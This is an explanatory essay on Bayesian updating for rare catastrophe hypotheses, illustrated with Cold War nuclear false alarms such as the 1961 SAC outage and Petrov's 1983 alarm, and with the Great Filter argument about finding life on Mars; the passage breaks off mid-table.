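# When an unlikely outcome makes a rare catastrophe hypothesis probable

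## How an unlikely outcome can support an unlikely hypothesis

In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with some degree of confidence in a hypothesis, observes an outcome, and adjusts that confidence according to how probable the outcome was if the hypothesis is true and how probable it was if the hypothesis is false. This works for any hypothesis, including very improbable ones about the fate of humanity, such as that an enemy has launched a nuclear attack, that a physics experiment will destroy the Earth, or that humans will soon die out. A *rare catastrophe hypothesis* is a claim of this sort, which is improbable before the evidence and, if true, means that a catastrophe has happened or will happen.

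A single observation can make a rare catastrophe hypothesis more probable than not. For this to happen, the observed outcome must be about as rare without the catastrophe as the catastrophe was beforehand, or rarer. If the catastrophe had one chance in a thousand, an outcome that would have occurred without it one time in ten leaves it improbable, but an outcome that would have occurred without it one time in ten thousand can make it very probable. The outcome must also be much more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, because an outcome that is equally rare in both cases doesn't support the hypothesis.

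### The odds form of Bayes's theorem

Three numbers decide the matter:

- p is the probability of the catastrophe hypothesis before the observation, called its *prior*.
- a is the probability of the outcome if the catastrophe hypothesis is true.
- b is the probability of the outcome if the catastrophe hypothesis is false, taking all the alternatives together.

The *posterior* of a hypothesis is its probability after the observation. If a hypothesis sets an objective probability for the outcome, that probability is the outcome's *chance* on the hypothesis. For example, the chance of heads is 1/2 on the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

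Before anyone looks, there are two ways for the outcome to occur. The hypothesis may be true and the outcome occur, which has probability p × a, or the hypothesis may be false and the outcome occur anyway, which has probability (1 − p) × b. Observing the outcome eliminates every other possibility, so the odds on the catastrophe are now the ratio of these two products:

posterior odds = p/(1 − p) × a/b

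This is Bayes's theorem in odds form. The first fraction is the prior odds, and a/b is the *likelihood ratio*. The posterior probability is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji Thomas, 2024), a paper on estimating extinction risk from the historical record, explains that evidence moves probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it.

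Raising a hypothesis and making it probable are different achievements. The outcome raises the catastrophe hypothesis whenever a is greater than b, however slightly. To make the hypothesis more probable than not, the posterior odds have to exceed 1, which requires

a/b > (1 − p)/p

If the prior is one in a thousand, the right-hand side is 999. An outcome fifty times more likely under the catastrophe hypothesis than under the alternatives is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the hypothesis's probability to just under 5%.

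The same inequality puts a ceiling on b. No probability is greater than 1, so a is at most 1, and the inequality can hold only if

b < p/(1 − p)

When p is small, the right-hand side is almost exactly p (0.001001 when p is 0.001), so the outcome has to be about as rare under the alternatives as the catastrophe was beforehand. When a is below 1, the limit falls in proportion, and b has to be smaller than a × p/(1 − p).

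The table shows this calculation with invented numbers. The prior probability of the catastrophe hypothesis is 0.001, and the outcome is certain if the hypothesis is true, so a is 1.

| b | Likelihood ratio a/b | Probability of seeing the outcome at all | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.1% | about 1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.1% | about 9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.20% | about 50% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.11% | about 91% |

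In a million situations of this kind, the catastrophe hypothesis would be true in 1,000, and the outcome would occur in all of them. The hypothesis would be false in the other 999,000, and the outcome would occur in 99,900 of those if b is 0.1, 999 if b is 0.001, and about 100 if b is 0.0001. The posterior is the share of cases with the outcome in which the hypothesis is true. False alarms outnumber true cases by about 100 to 1 when b is 0.1, but are only about a tenth as numerous as true cases when b is 0.0001.

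Base-rate neglect is the mistake of looking at the likelihood ratio and forgetting the prior. Thomas gives the example of a patient, Jones, who tests negative for a disease, when fewer than 1% of people with the disease test negative. Someone who was highly confident beforehand that Jones had the disease may reasonably remain quite confident of it, even though the result can be said to rule out the disease "at 99% confidence". The second row of the table has the same structure, with Jones's good health in the place of the catastrophe. If the prior probability that she is healthy is one in a thousand, healthy people always test negative, and exactly 1% of ill people test negative, then her negative result raises the probability that she is healthy to only about 9%.

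A small b supports the catastrophe hypothesis only if a is larger. Any particular sequence of heads and tails from twenty tosses of a fair coin has a chance of just under one in a million, yet every set of twenty tosses produces one. If the outcome has a probability of one in a million on the catastrophe hypothesis as well, the ratio is 1 and the prior does not change. If a is 0.0001 and b is 0.001, the outcome is unlikely on either view, and it *lowers* a prior of 0.001 to about 0.0001. But a need not be large. With a at one in a hundred and b at one in a million, the ratio is ten thousand and the same prior rises to 91%, as in the last row of the table. Strong support therefore requires a *relatively chancy outcome*, one whose chance is much lower on the alternatives than on the hypothesis under test.

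### How often an observation can do this

Outcomes that would make the catastrophe hypothesis probable are themselves unlikely, as the third column of the table shows, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. For anyone who revises by Bayes's theorem, the posterior expected before an observation equals the prior, p. The expected posterior is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by the posterior it would produce. Each product is the probability that the outcome occurs and the hypothesis is true, so the sum is the probability that the hypothesis is true, which is p.

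In the last row of the table, the outcome has a probability of about 0.0011, and seeing it would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.91. The outcome has a probability of about 0.9989 of not happening, which would lower the probability of the hypothesis to zero, because the outcome is certain if the hypothesis is true. The average of 0.91 and zero, weighted by how likely each case is, is 0.001, which is the person's initial probability for the hypothesis.

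Let q be the probability that an observation will bring the hypothesis to 50% or more. Those cases contribute at least q/2 to the average posterior, which equals the prior p, and the other cases cannot contribute a negative amount. So q/2 is at most p, and q is at most 2p. Someone with a prior of one in a thousand can therefore assign a probability of at most two in a thousand to evidence ever raising the catastrophe hypothesis to 50% or more. This bound also covers a long series of observations, because we can treat everything up to the moment when the posterior first reaches 50% as a single observation. The bound is tighter for higher posteriors, and the probability of being at 90% or more after an observation is at most p/0.9, or about 0.11% in this example.

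*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calls a distribution of posteriors "Bayes plausible" if it averages to the prior, and proves that Bayesian rationality puts no other restriction on it. The paper's opening example reaches the 2p bound exactly. A judge gives a probability of 0.3 to a defendant's guilt and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. A prosecutor, who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. A result that points to guilt then raises the judge's probability to exactly 50%, so half of the people convicted are innocent. Such a result occurs 60% of the time, twice the prior of 30%. In the notation used above, a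 is 1 and b is 3/7, which is exactly the threshold p/(1 − p) when p is 0.3.

The bound can also be used to check one's own reasoning. If someone considers ten separate catastrophe hypotheses and gives each a prior of one in a thousand, their own probabilities imply at most a 2% chance that evidence will raise any of them to even odds. Someone who reaches such a conclusion every few months has probably set some of the priors, or some of the values of b, too low.

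### What b has to include

Most of the difficulty in using the formula is in estimating b. It is the probability of the outcome averaged over every way the catastrophe hypothesis could be false, with each alternative weighted by its probability. An easy mistake is to use only the outcome's probability under the most ordinary alternative, in which nothing unusual is going on.

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis (1980) works out an average of the same kind for a coin. A person is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. The person's confidence in heads should be the sum of each chance multiplied by the confidence in it, which is 62%, although the chance of heads is not 62% on any of the three hypotheses.

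The average should include the possibility that the model that supplied b is wrong. In the last row of the table, b was 0.0001 and the posterior was 91%. If, given no catastrophe, there is a 1% probability that the model is wrong and b is really 0.1, the average becomes 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011. This is eleven times the model's figure, and it lowers the posterior from 91% to about 48%.

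The probability of no catastrophe and a mistaken model also rises to about 48%, from 1%. The probability of no catastrophe and a correct model falls from almost 99% to less than 5%. The outcome therefore makes the ordinary explanation very unlikely, but leaves the two unusual explanations about equally probable.

A smaller value of b from the same model would barely raise the posterior. If the model gave b as one in a trillion, the 1% chance that the model is wrong would still contribute 0.001 to the average, and the posterior would rise only from 48% to 50%. Raising it further requires showing that the model is less likely to be wrong, or that the outcome would be improbable even if the model were wrong.

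Errors of this kind matter much less for a large probability. A 1% probability that a is 0.1 instead of 1 lowers the average value of a only to 0.991. Small probabilities are more sensitive because a slight possibility of a much larger value can dominate the average. The prior is also a small probability, so allowing for error in it can make the catastrophe hypothesis more probable. Suppose a person is 99% confident that 0.001 is the right prior but allows a 1% probability that the right figure is 0.1. The prior is then in effect about 0.002, and with the corrected value of b the posterior is about 64%.

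Several outcomes together can raise a hypothesis's probability past a threshold that none of them reaches alone. Three outcomes with a likelihood ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000 if the ratios multiply, which raises a prior of 0.001 to 50%. The ratios multiply only if the outcomes are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that if the hypothesis is true, learning that one outcome occurred doesn't change the probability of the others. If a single fault would produce all three outcomes, b for the three together is 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the posterior is 1%.

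Independence can also fail in a less obvious way. Suppose someone tosses Lewis's coin twice. The tosses are independent on each of his three hypotheses. But the probability of two heads, averaged over the hypotheses, is about 42%, while squaring the 62% probability of heads on a single toss gives 38%. The two figures differ because a first head makes it more credible that the coin is the one with an 80% chance of heads. Since b usually stands for a mixture of alternatives, we have to multiply within each alternative before averaging.

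A further piece of evidence may add nothing, even if it would have been informative alone. Thomas describes a man, Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out its bias. Whenever the coin lands heads, there is a known chance that his dog will bark. The dog never barks. Someone who knew only this would have reason to think that the coin seldom lands heads. But Jacob has counted the heads, and given that number, the chance of the dog staying silent is the same whatever the coin's bias, so treating the silence as extra evidence about the bias would be double counting.

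The way the outcome is described can also distort b. Adding detail to a description never makes the outcome more probable and usually makes it less so. Suppose that, without any catastrophe, an instrument has a one in ten chance of giving a certain reading once during the day, and that every minute is equally likely. The chance that it gives the reading at exactly 3:07 p.m. is then 1,440 times smaller. Using this smaller number for b while leaving a at 1 gives a posterior of about 94%, when the right answer is 1%. The minute must be included in both a and b. If the catastrophe would have produced the reading at some minute of the day, with every minute equally likely, then a also shrinks by a factor of 1,440 and the ratio stays at 10. A detail that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other is evidence, so it should be included in both numbers.

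A person can make the same error by adjusting the hypothesis instead of the outcome. If a catastrophe could have revealed itself through any one of a thousand equally likely signs, then each sign had only a small probability under the catastrophe hypothesis before anyone looked. It is a mistake to set a to 1 for whichever sign appeared. A narrower hypothesis could make that sign certain, but it would have only a thousandth of the original prior.

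Philosophers do not always agree on how to describe the evidence. Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) considers how the evolution of intelligent life on Earth bears on whether such life evolves easily. Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White take the evidence to be that life evolved on *this* planet, a particular planet picked out in advance. On that description, the evidence strongly favours the view that life evolves easily. With invented chances of one in ten per planet on that view and one in a billion on the rival view, the likelihood ratio is 100 million. Bostrom takes the evidence to be that life evolved on *our* planet, whichever planet that is. If the universe is so large that intelligent life would have evolved somewhere on either view, then there would be observers who find that it evolved on their planet whichever view is true, and the ratio is 1. He adds that if a hypothesis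 made intelligent life unlikely to evolve anywhere at all, the existence of such life would count against that hypothesis. The dispute is about whether one may identify the planet independently of the fact that observers live on it, which arithmetic cannot settle.

### Chances, observers and rates

When a hypothesis comes with a known chance for the outcome, Lewis's *Principal Principle* supplies the value of a or b. It says that if a person knows that the chance of an outcome is x, their degree of belief in the outcome should normally be x too. The word "normally" allows for what Lewis calls inadmissible evidence, which bears on the outcome other than through its chance. A report that a coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses is admissible. Someone who reads it and remains certain that the coin is fair should still have a 50% degree of belief in heads on the next toss. A witness's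 report of how that next toss came out would be inadmissible. For an alternative such as "the model is wrong in some way that nobody has thought of", there is no known chance, so the value is a matter of judgement.

Some of the hardest cases involve an *observation selection effect*, a limit on what people can observe that arises because they must exist to observe anything. Bostrom introduces the idea with a more familiar kind of selection, a fishing net that cannot hold fish under six inches long. If the net catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, the catch is no evidence that the pond lacks smaller fish, because it would have looked the same either way. Thomas changes the story so that someone designed the net to be able to catch every fish in the pond. The width of its holes is then evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net still could not have caught one.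 So a and b may differ even when a person could not have observed anything else, and one has to work out both from everything the person knows.

Two further assumptions concern evidence about which observer you are. The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), which Bostrom put forward in *Anthropic Bias*, is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your *reference class* who actually exist. The reference class is the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from, for example all humans who ever live. According to the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply.

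SSA and SIA have opposite effects. Suppose the world contains either 10 people or 100, and you find out which of them you are. SSA gives you a 1/10 probability of being that person in the small world and 1/100 in the large one, so the discovery favours the small world by a factor of ten. SIA favours the large world by the same factor, so the two effects cancel if you accept both assumptions. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, argues that neither has to be a separate assumption, because a carefully worded Principal Principle already yields versions of both for cases where the chances are known. Which assumptions you accept matters when your evidence is your own position among all the people who ever live, or when a chance event determines how many people there will be. In the second case, SSA can assign an outcome a probability far from its known chance, which conflicts with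 the Principal Principle.

The *low-rate hypothesis*, the claim that catastrophes of some kind seldom happen, is different from a rare catastrophe hypothesis. It may be quite probable from the start, and evidence for it (a long record of survival, if Thomas is right about how to read such records) makes any particular catastrophe less probable. Bayes's theorem applies to both hypotheses, and the result for the low-rate hypothesis affects the prior for the catastrophe. Suppose a person thinks the annual chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The prior for a catastrophe this year is the average, about 0.005. If the record then makes the person 90% confident in the lower rate, the prior drops to about 0.0011. For an outcome that is certain if the catastrophe is under way to make the catastrophe more probable than not, b, the outcome's probability on the alternatives,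 originally had to be below about 0.005. Now it has to be below about 0.0011, which is nearly five times lower.

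## Warnings of nuclear attack

A warning of nuclear attack is a simple case for Bayes's theorem. The catastrophe hypothesis is that an enemy has launched missiles, and the outcome is a signal, such as a message on a screen or the sudden silence of a radar station. The person who receives the signal exists whether or not the attack is real, so observation selection effects don't complicate the calculation. Officers in the United States and the Soviet Union received many such warnings during the Cold War, and none came from a real attack. They usually had only minutes to estimate b, the probability of receiving the same signal without an attack.

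### The lost connections of November 1961

On 24 November 1961, officers at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, saw signal-board lights indicating trouble with the country's missile-warning radars. The radars, at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska, were there to detect Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. The officers tried to call NORAD, the North American air defence command, in Colorado Springs, but the lines were dead.

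Fryklund (1962) described what the officers knew in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a *Washington Star* article. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have good reason to destroy the radars first, and its missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. But although a crisis over Berlin was at its height, intelligence had no reports of Soviet preparations and judged that a Soviet attack then would only wound the United States and ensure the Soviet Union's own destruction. An equipment failure also seemed unlikely, because there were duplicate circuits that in theory could not all fail together. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway. Communications returned after just over four minutes, and no bomber took off. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, quote a *New York Times* report in which Power explained that he did not alert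 the president because he suspected a signal failure.

The probability of an attack depends heavily on whether the circuits really were separate, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that, without an attack, the links to Thule and NORAD each fail one night in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both links fail on the same night one time in a million. Suppose also that the probability of an attack that night is one in 100,000 (about 0.4% over a year), and that an attack has an even chance of cutting both links. If both links fail, the odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of 83%. But if both links pass through one relay that fails one night in a thousand, they fail together about one night in a thousand. This makes b a thousand times larger, and the probability of an attack is only about 0.5%.

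The real network had a weakness of this kind. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radars, Thule sent its data by two separate routes. One ran through a submarine cable to Newfoundland and then overland by microwave relay. The other, fully operational only ten weeks before the alert, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador. Both routes ended at Colorado Springs, where NORAD's centre passed the data on to SAC. The second route therefore protected against a broken cable in the Atlantic but not against a fault near Colorado Springs. Fryklund reported that the backup lines all ran together at one point, where the trouble occurred. In *DEFCON Diaries*, the technology writer James Chiles (2014) attributes the failure to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near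 Colorado Springs.

A shared relay makes joint failure much more likely even if it causes only a small fraction of each link's failures. If it causes a tenth of them, both links fail together about one night in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independent links would. If it causes a hundredth, they fail together eleven times as often. Even if SAC's officers did not know of a shared relay, a 1% probability that one existed would be enough to lower the 83% in the example to about 31%.

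Simultaneous failures support the attack hypothesis because a single attack would cause both. Any other event that would cause both is a rival explanation. SAC had experienced such an event that May. Chiles relates that American radicals dynamited three microwave towers and interrupted SAC's alert network. The incident briefly raised fears of Soviet sabotage ahead of an attack.

Later accounts add a check by an airborne crew. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says that SAC radioed a B-52 bomber flying near Thule, whose crew then called the radar station. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation also says that direct contact between a bomber and a radar station averted a response, while Chiles says only that SAC used short-wave radio to establish that no attack had taken place. Fryklund's article does not mention an aircraft, perhaps because the flights were still secret. A B-52 that crashed in Greenland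 in 1968 was secretly monitoring the Thule radar, according to the National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"*. The two foundations are not reliable on every detail. Both say that SAC lost contact with three radar stations, but the third, in England, did not begin operating until September 1963.

If the check happened as they describe, it was valuable because the radio signal did not pass through Colorado. Suppose the station had only a one in a hundred chance of answering and reporting nothing wrong after an attack that cut the links, but would almost certainly do so if there had been no attack. Its answer would then divide the odds of an attack by about a hundred. Even an officer who wrongly believed that the links were independent, and so put the probability of an attack at 83%, would have had to lower it to about 5%.

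### Five missiles in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a secret control centre near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The display showed the word "LAUNCH". Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to decide whether the United States had fired a missile. The alarm sounded again within minutes, and the system soon indicated five launches. Petrov told his commander that the information was false. He later described the night in an Associated Press interview, which the *Los Angeles Times* published as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). TIME reported after his death that a six-month investigation had found the cause: the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

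Petrov had reason to question both terms of the likelihood ratio. According to an article by Todd DePastino, the satellite system was new and the Soviet authorities had rushed it into service. False reports were more likely than from equipment with a long record, which made b larger. The Sun Journal describes Petrov wondering why there were only five missiles, since this did not fit his training. An attacker who hoped to survive would try to destroy as many Soviet weapons as possible at the start, so a, the probability of a report of five launches given an attack, was small.

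The table shows how the two doubts combine, using invented figures. The prior probability of an attack that night is one in 10,000.

| | A false report of about five launches occurs one night in 100,000 | A false report of about five launches occurs one night in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **An attack would certainly produce this report** | 91% | 1% |
| **An attack would produce this report one time in 100** | 9% | 0.01% |

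Either doubt alone is enough to make an attack improbable. If both apply, the siren is as likely to sound without an attack as with one, so hearing it doesn't change the probability of an attack.

The repeated alarms were much weaker evidence of an attack than independent alarms would have been, because all five came from the same system and one patch of bright cloud could trigger several in a row. After the first false report, four more were not especially surprising.

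Soviet ground radar, which Petrov trusted more than the satellites, did not confirm the launches. However, radar could detect missiles only once they came into range, well after launch. Until then it would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were on their way, so the lack of a detection had a likelihood ratio of 1. It became strong evidence against an attack only after real missiles should have appeared.

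"I was only 50/50," Petrov told the Associated Press, and he said that his task was to decide how reliable the computer's information was. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reprints his earlier remark to the *Washington Post* that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". The reasons he gave make a good case against the attack hypothesis, but he had no measured error rate for the satellites, and his confidence was much lower than the last cell of the table suggests.

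Someone who thinks a real attack and a false alarm are each 50% likely can still have a strong reason to report one rather than the other. Reporting a real attack might have led to a retaliatory strike, while mistakenly reporting a false alarm would have left the Soviet leadership with less warning time. In the same article, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general and an expert on nuclear forces, played down the importance of Petrov's choice, saying that the leadership would have waited for confirmation from the radars in any case.

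### How often the warnings were false

Warning systems produced false alarms from the beginning. The Air Defense Command's history records that on 5 October 1960, days after the Thule radar began operating, the rising Moon set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD. The staff treated the alarm as false because the system predicted no points of impact. Engineers removed the Moon's echoes from the data, then had to deal with false reports from passing vehicles, test equipment and orbiting satellites.

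On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, explains that software simulating an attack had somehow entered the live warning display. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. Notes by William Odom, the military assistant who supposedly made the calls, came out in 2020 and cast doubt on this story. Brzezinski may have confused two false alarms.

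The attack appeared simultaneously on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre. Together, the three displays were no more informative than one, because they all showed the same computer's output. The satellites could provide a separate check, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they had not confirmed any missiles after six minutes.

Three more false alarms occurred in 1980, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles launched, which was normally "000". On 3 June a faulty chip worth 46 cents apparently replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the radars and satellites showed nothing unusual. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause another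 false alert. The earlier history supports his warning, because engineers had repeatedly fixed one cause and then encountered a different one. An estimate of b based only on known faults would have been too low each time.

Official counts allow a rougher but broader estimate. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe three stages in the US response to a warning. If one sensor system gives a possible sign of attack, NORAD holds a Missile Display Conference to evaluate it. If a second system seems to confirm the sign, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. High confidence in the warning leads to a Missile Attack Conference, in which the president decides whether to launch. From 1977 to 1983 there were 999 display conferences, with between 43 and 255 each year. There were two threat conferences in each of three of those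 years and none in the other four. No attack conference is known to have taken place in the United States.

There were therefore about two display conferences every five days, and six threat conferences in 2,556 days, an average of one every 426 days. If these rates held, b for a threat conference on any given day was about one in 426. Even if an attack was certain to produce a threat conference, the prior for that day had to be above about one in 426 for the conference to make an attack more likely than not. An officer whose prior was one in a million should have raised it to about 0.04% after a threat conference.

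### The same warning in a crisis

The prior varies from day to day. If a crisis raises it from one in a million to one in a thousand, the same conference brings the probability of an attack to about 30%. An officer may therefore be right to dismiss a warning one week and to take an identical signal from the same equipment very seriously in another.

The US procedure made some allowance for the prior probability of an attack. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) compares strategic intelligence about the chance of war to a Bayesian prior. It quotes Bruce Blair, a historian of nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. Blair considered this dangerous because a single false alarm during a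 tense period could be enough to produce that confidence.

The counts suggest that he was right to worry. Alarms from a single sensor system would occur on about a third of all days. An alarm no more unusual than that could multiply the odds of an attack by about three at most. During a crisis, it would raise a prior of one in a thousand to only about 0.3%, far short of high confidence. A more convincing report from one sensor would raise the odds further, but the rule of two sources out of three did not measure how much further.

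Barrett and colleagues also report that in a crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs were responsible. The events of 1961 show the problem with this. Ordinary faults still occur during crises, so a crisis raises the prior probability of an attack but does not by itself make an outage less likely without one. An analyst who raises the prior because of the crisis, and then also assumes because of the crisis that any fault is hostile, would be counting the crisis twice.

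Petrov's alarm came when Soviet leaders had a particularly high prior for an attack. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior figures in the Soviet leadership, armed forces and intelligence services feared a Western first strike in 1983, to varying degrees. In the table of invented figures above, raising the prior from one in 10,000 to one in 100 increases the upper right cell from 1% to about 50%, but the lower right cell only to 1%. A leader with this higher prior who considered only the satellites' unreliability would have thought an attack about as likely as not, while one who also considered the small number of missiles would still have thought it very unlikely.

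A crisis can also make a false alarm more dangerous by changing how people respond. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan suggested that officials in a tenser period might have launched bombers in response to the alarms of 1979 and 1980. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect a US alert, mistake it for preparations to attack, and raise their own forces' readiness, and an official could not rule it out. The US response to a false signal would then have made a real attack more likely.

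### A model of war by mistake

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often a false alarm would end in war. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events would lead to a failure. For war to start this way, a false alarm must occur, officials must escalate it to a leader for a decision, and the leader must order a launch. In calm periods, the model requires signs of attack from two kinds of sensor before a warning can reach a leader. In a crisis, an alarm from one kind may be enough if nobody explains it in time. The model also includes cases in which one country mistakes nuclear terrorism for an attack by the other.

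In the model, false alarms arrive at random at a constant average rate. If the average number of mistaken launches is x per year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−x). The time needed to explain an alarm is also random. If it averages y minutes and leaders have w minutes to decide, the probability that the alarm is still unexplained when they must act is e^(−w/y). If explaining an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average and leaders have 16 minutes, that probability is about 1%. If missiles seem to come from a submarine close to the coast, leaders may have almost no time, and nearly every such alarm would still be unexplained when they must act.

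The alarm rates are the official counts for 1977 to 1983. The annual probability of a crisis is between 0 and 6%, most likely 2%, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. There is much less evidence about what a leader would do. For an event that has not happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then update on the n non-events. This gives the distribution (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, where p is here the event's unknown probability. The mean of this distribution is 1/(n + 2).

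The only suitable case found in calm conditions was in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. Based on that single case, the average probability of a launch after such a warning is one in three. No suitable case was found during a crisis, so the average there is one in two. These figures are high because of the lack of data and the choice of prior, not because leaders have shown they are willing to launch.

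The model's estimates of the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the two countries are as follows.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken launch can happen in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| A mistaken launch can happen only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The first range spans a factor of 350 and the second a factor of 5,000. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. One trend is that the estimates fall when there is more time to decide. For example, the median in the first row would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

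Barrett and colleagues also assume in their model that Soviet and Russian warning systems behave like American ones, and that the old alarm rates still apply. They could not check the second assumption because NORAD had not released figures on false alarms since the mid-1980s. They point out that in October 2010, 50 US nuclear missiles lost contact with their controllers for 45 minutes, a failure that resembles the one in 1961. RAND, a US research organisation, later reported that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

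## Finding life on Mars

If scientists found that life had arisen on Mars independently of life on Earth, the discovery would be evidence that humanity is unlikely ever to spread beyond the solar system and may die out first. The argument also relies on the fact that astronomers have seen no alien civilisations.

### The Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars. Many have planets, and many are much older than the Sun, so it seems there should be many civilisations even if each star has only a small chance of producing one. The conflict between this expectation and the lack of any evidence of aliens is the *Fermi paradox*.

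Even a single civilisation that wanted to spread would make itself visible. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, or perhaps twenty million at a hundredth of the speed of light. Both periods are short compared with the billions of years that intelligent life took to evolve on Earth. A preference for staying at home could explain why we see no other civilisations only if practically every civilisation had it.

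In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the space around it: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple single cells, complex single cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with large brains, our present stage, and a wave of colonisation. As far as anyone can see, no planet around any of a billion trillion stars has completed all nine. At least one step must therefore be very improbable, or several fairly improbable. Hanson calls the whole obstacle the *Great Filter*.

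Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, express the idea with three quantities. N is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, p is the probability that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q is the probability that a civilisation like ours goes on to become visible across the universe. The expected number of visible civilisations is N × p × q. We have seen none, which suggests that this number is not much more than 1. N may be about 10²², so p × q can't be much more than 10⁻²². If p were as high as one in a million, q would have to be about 10⁻¹⁶ or less.

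The catastrophe hypothesis is that the filter is ahead of us, so that q is tiny and almost every civilisation at our stage fails. Few kinds of disaster would stop so many civilisations. Bostrom considers asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes poor candidates, because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A better candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys its discoverers. But a filter ahead need not mean extinction. Hanson mentions that interstellar travel may be far harder than it looks, in which case people might survive for a very long time without leaving the solar system. The probabilities below for a filter ahead include such futures.

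### Why Mars would be informative

The history of life on Earth is a poor guide to the filter's position. Every step succeeded here, but because of the observation selection effect that Bostrom describes, that does not show that the steps were easy. The speed of each step is also weak evidence of its difficulty. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the fourth and fifth locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is ten times as hard. Similarly, life may have appeared on Earth within half a billion years of the planet's cooling even if it would normally take far longer than a planet remains habitable.

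Mars is different because people would be here to examine its rocks whether or not anything had ever lived there. Bostrom argues that if life started independently on two planets around the same star, it must have started millions of times in the galaxy. The origin of life would then not be improbable enough to explain why we have found no other civilizations, which makes it more likely that the improbable step is still to come.

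Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The filter is ahead, with a prior of 10%, or the origin of life is the hard step, with a prior of 90%. The chance of finding independent life on Mars is 20% if the filter is ahead and 0.1% if the origin of life is hard. After a discovery, the probability that the filter is ahead is

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.02 / 0.0209

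or about 96%.

### A hard step between microbes and people

This calculation leaves out a third possibility, that life starts easily but some later step our ancestors already passed is very improbable. Bostrom's candidates include the evolution of complex cells from simple ones, which took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened only once. Splitting the 90% equally between the two kinds of past filter changes the answer greatly.

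| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of finding simple life | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter is ahead | 10% | 20% | 2% | about 18% |
| The origin of life is hard | 45% | 0.1% | 0.045% | about 0.4% |
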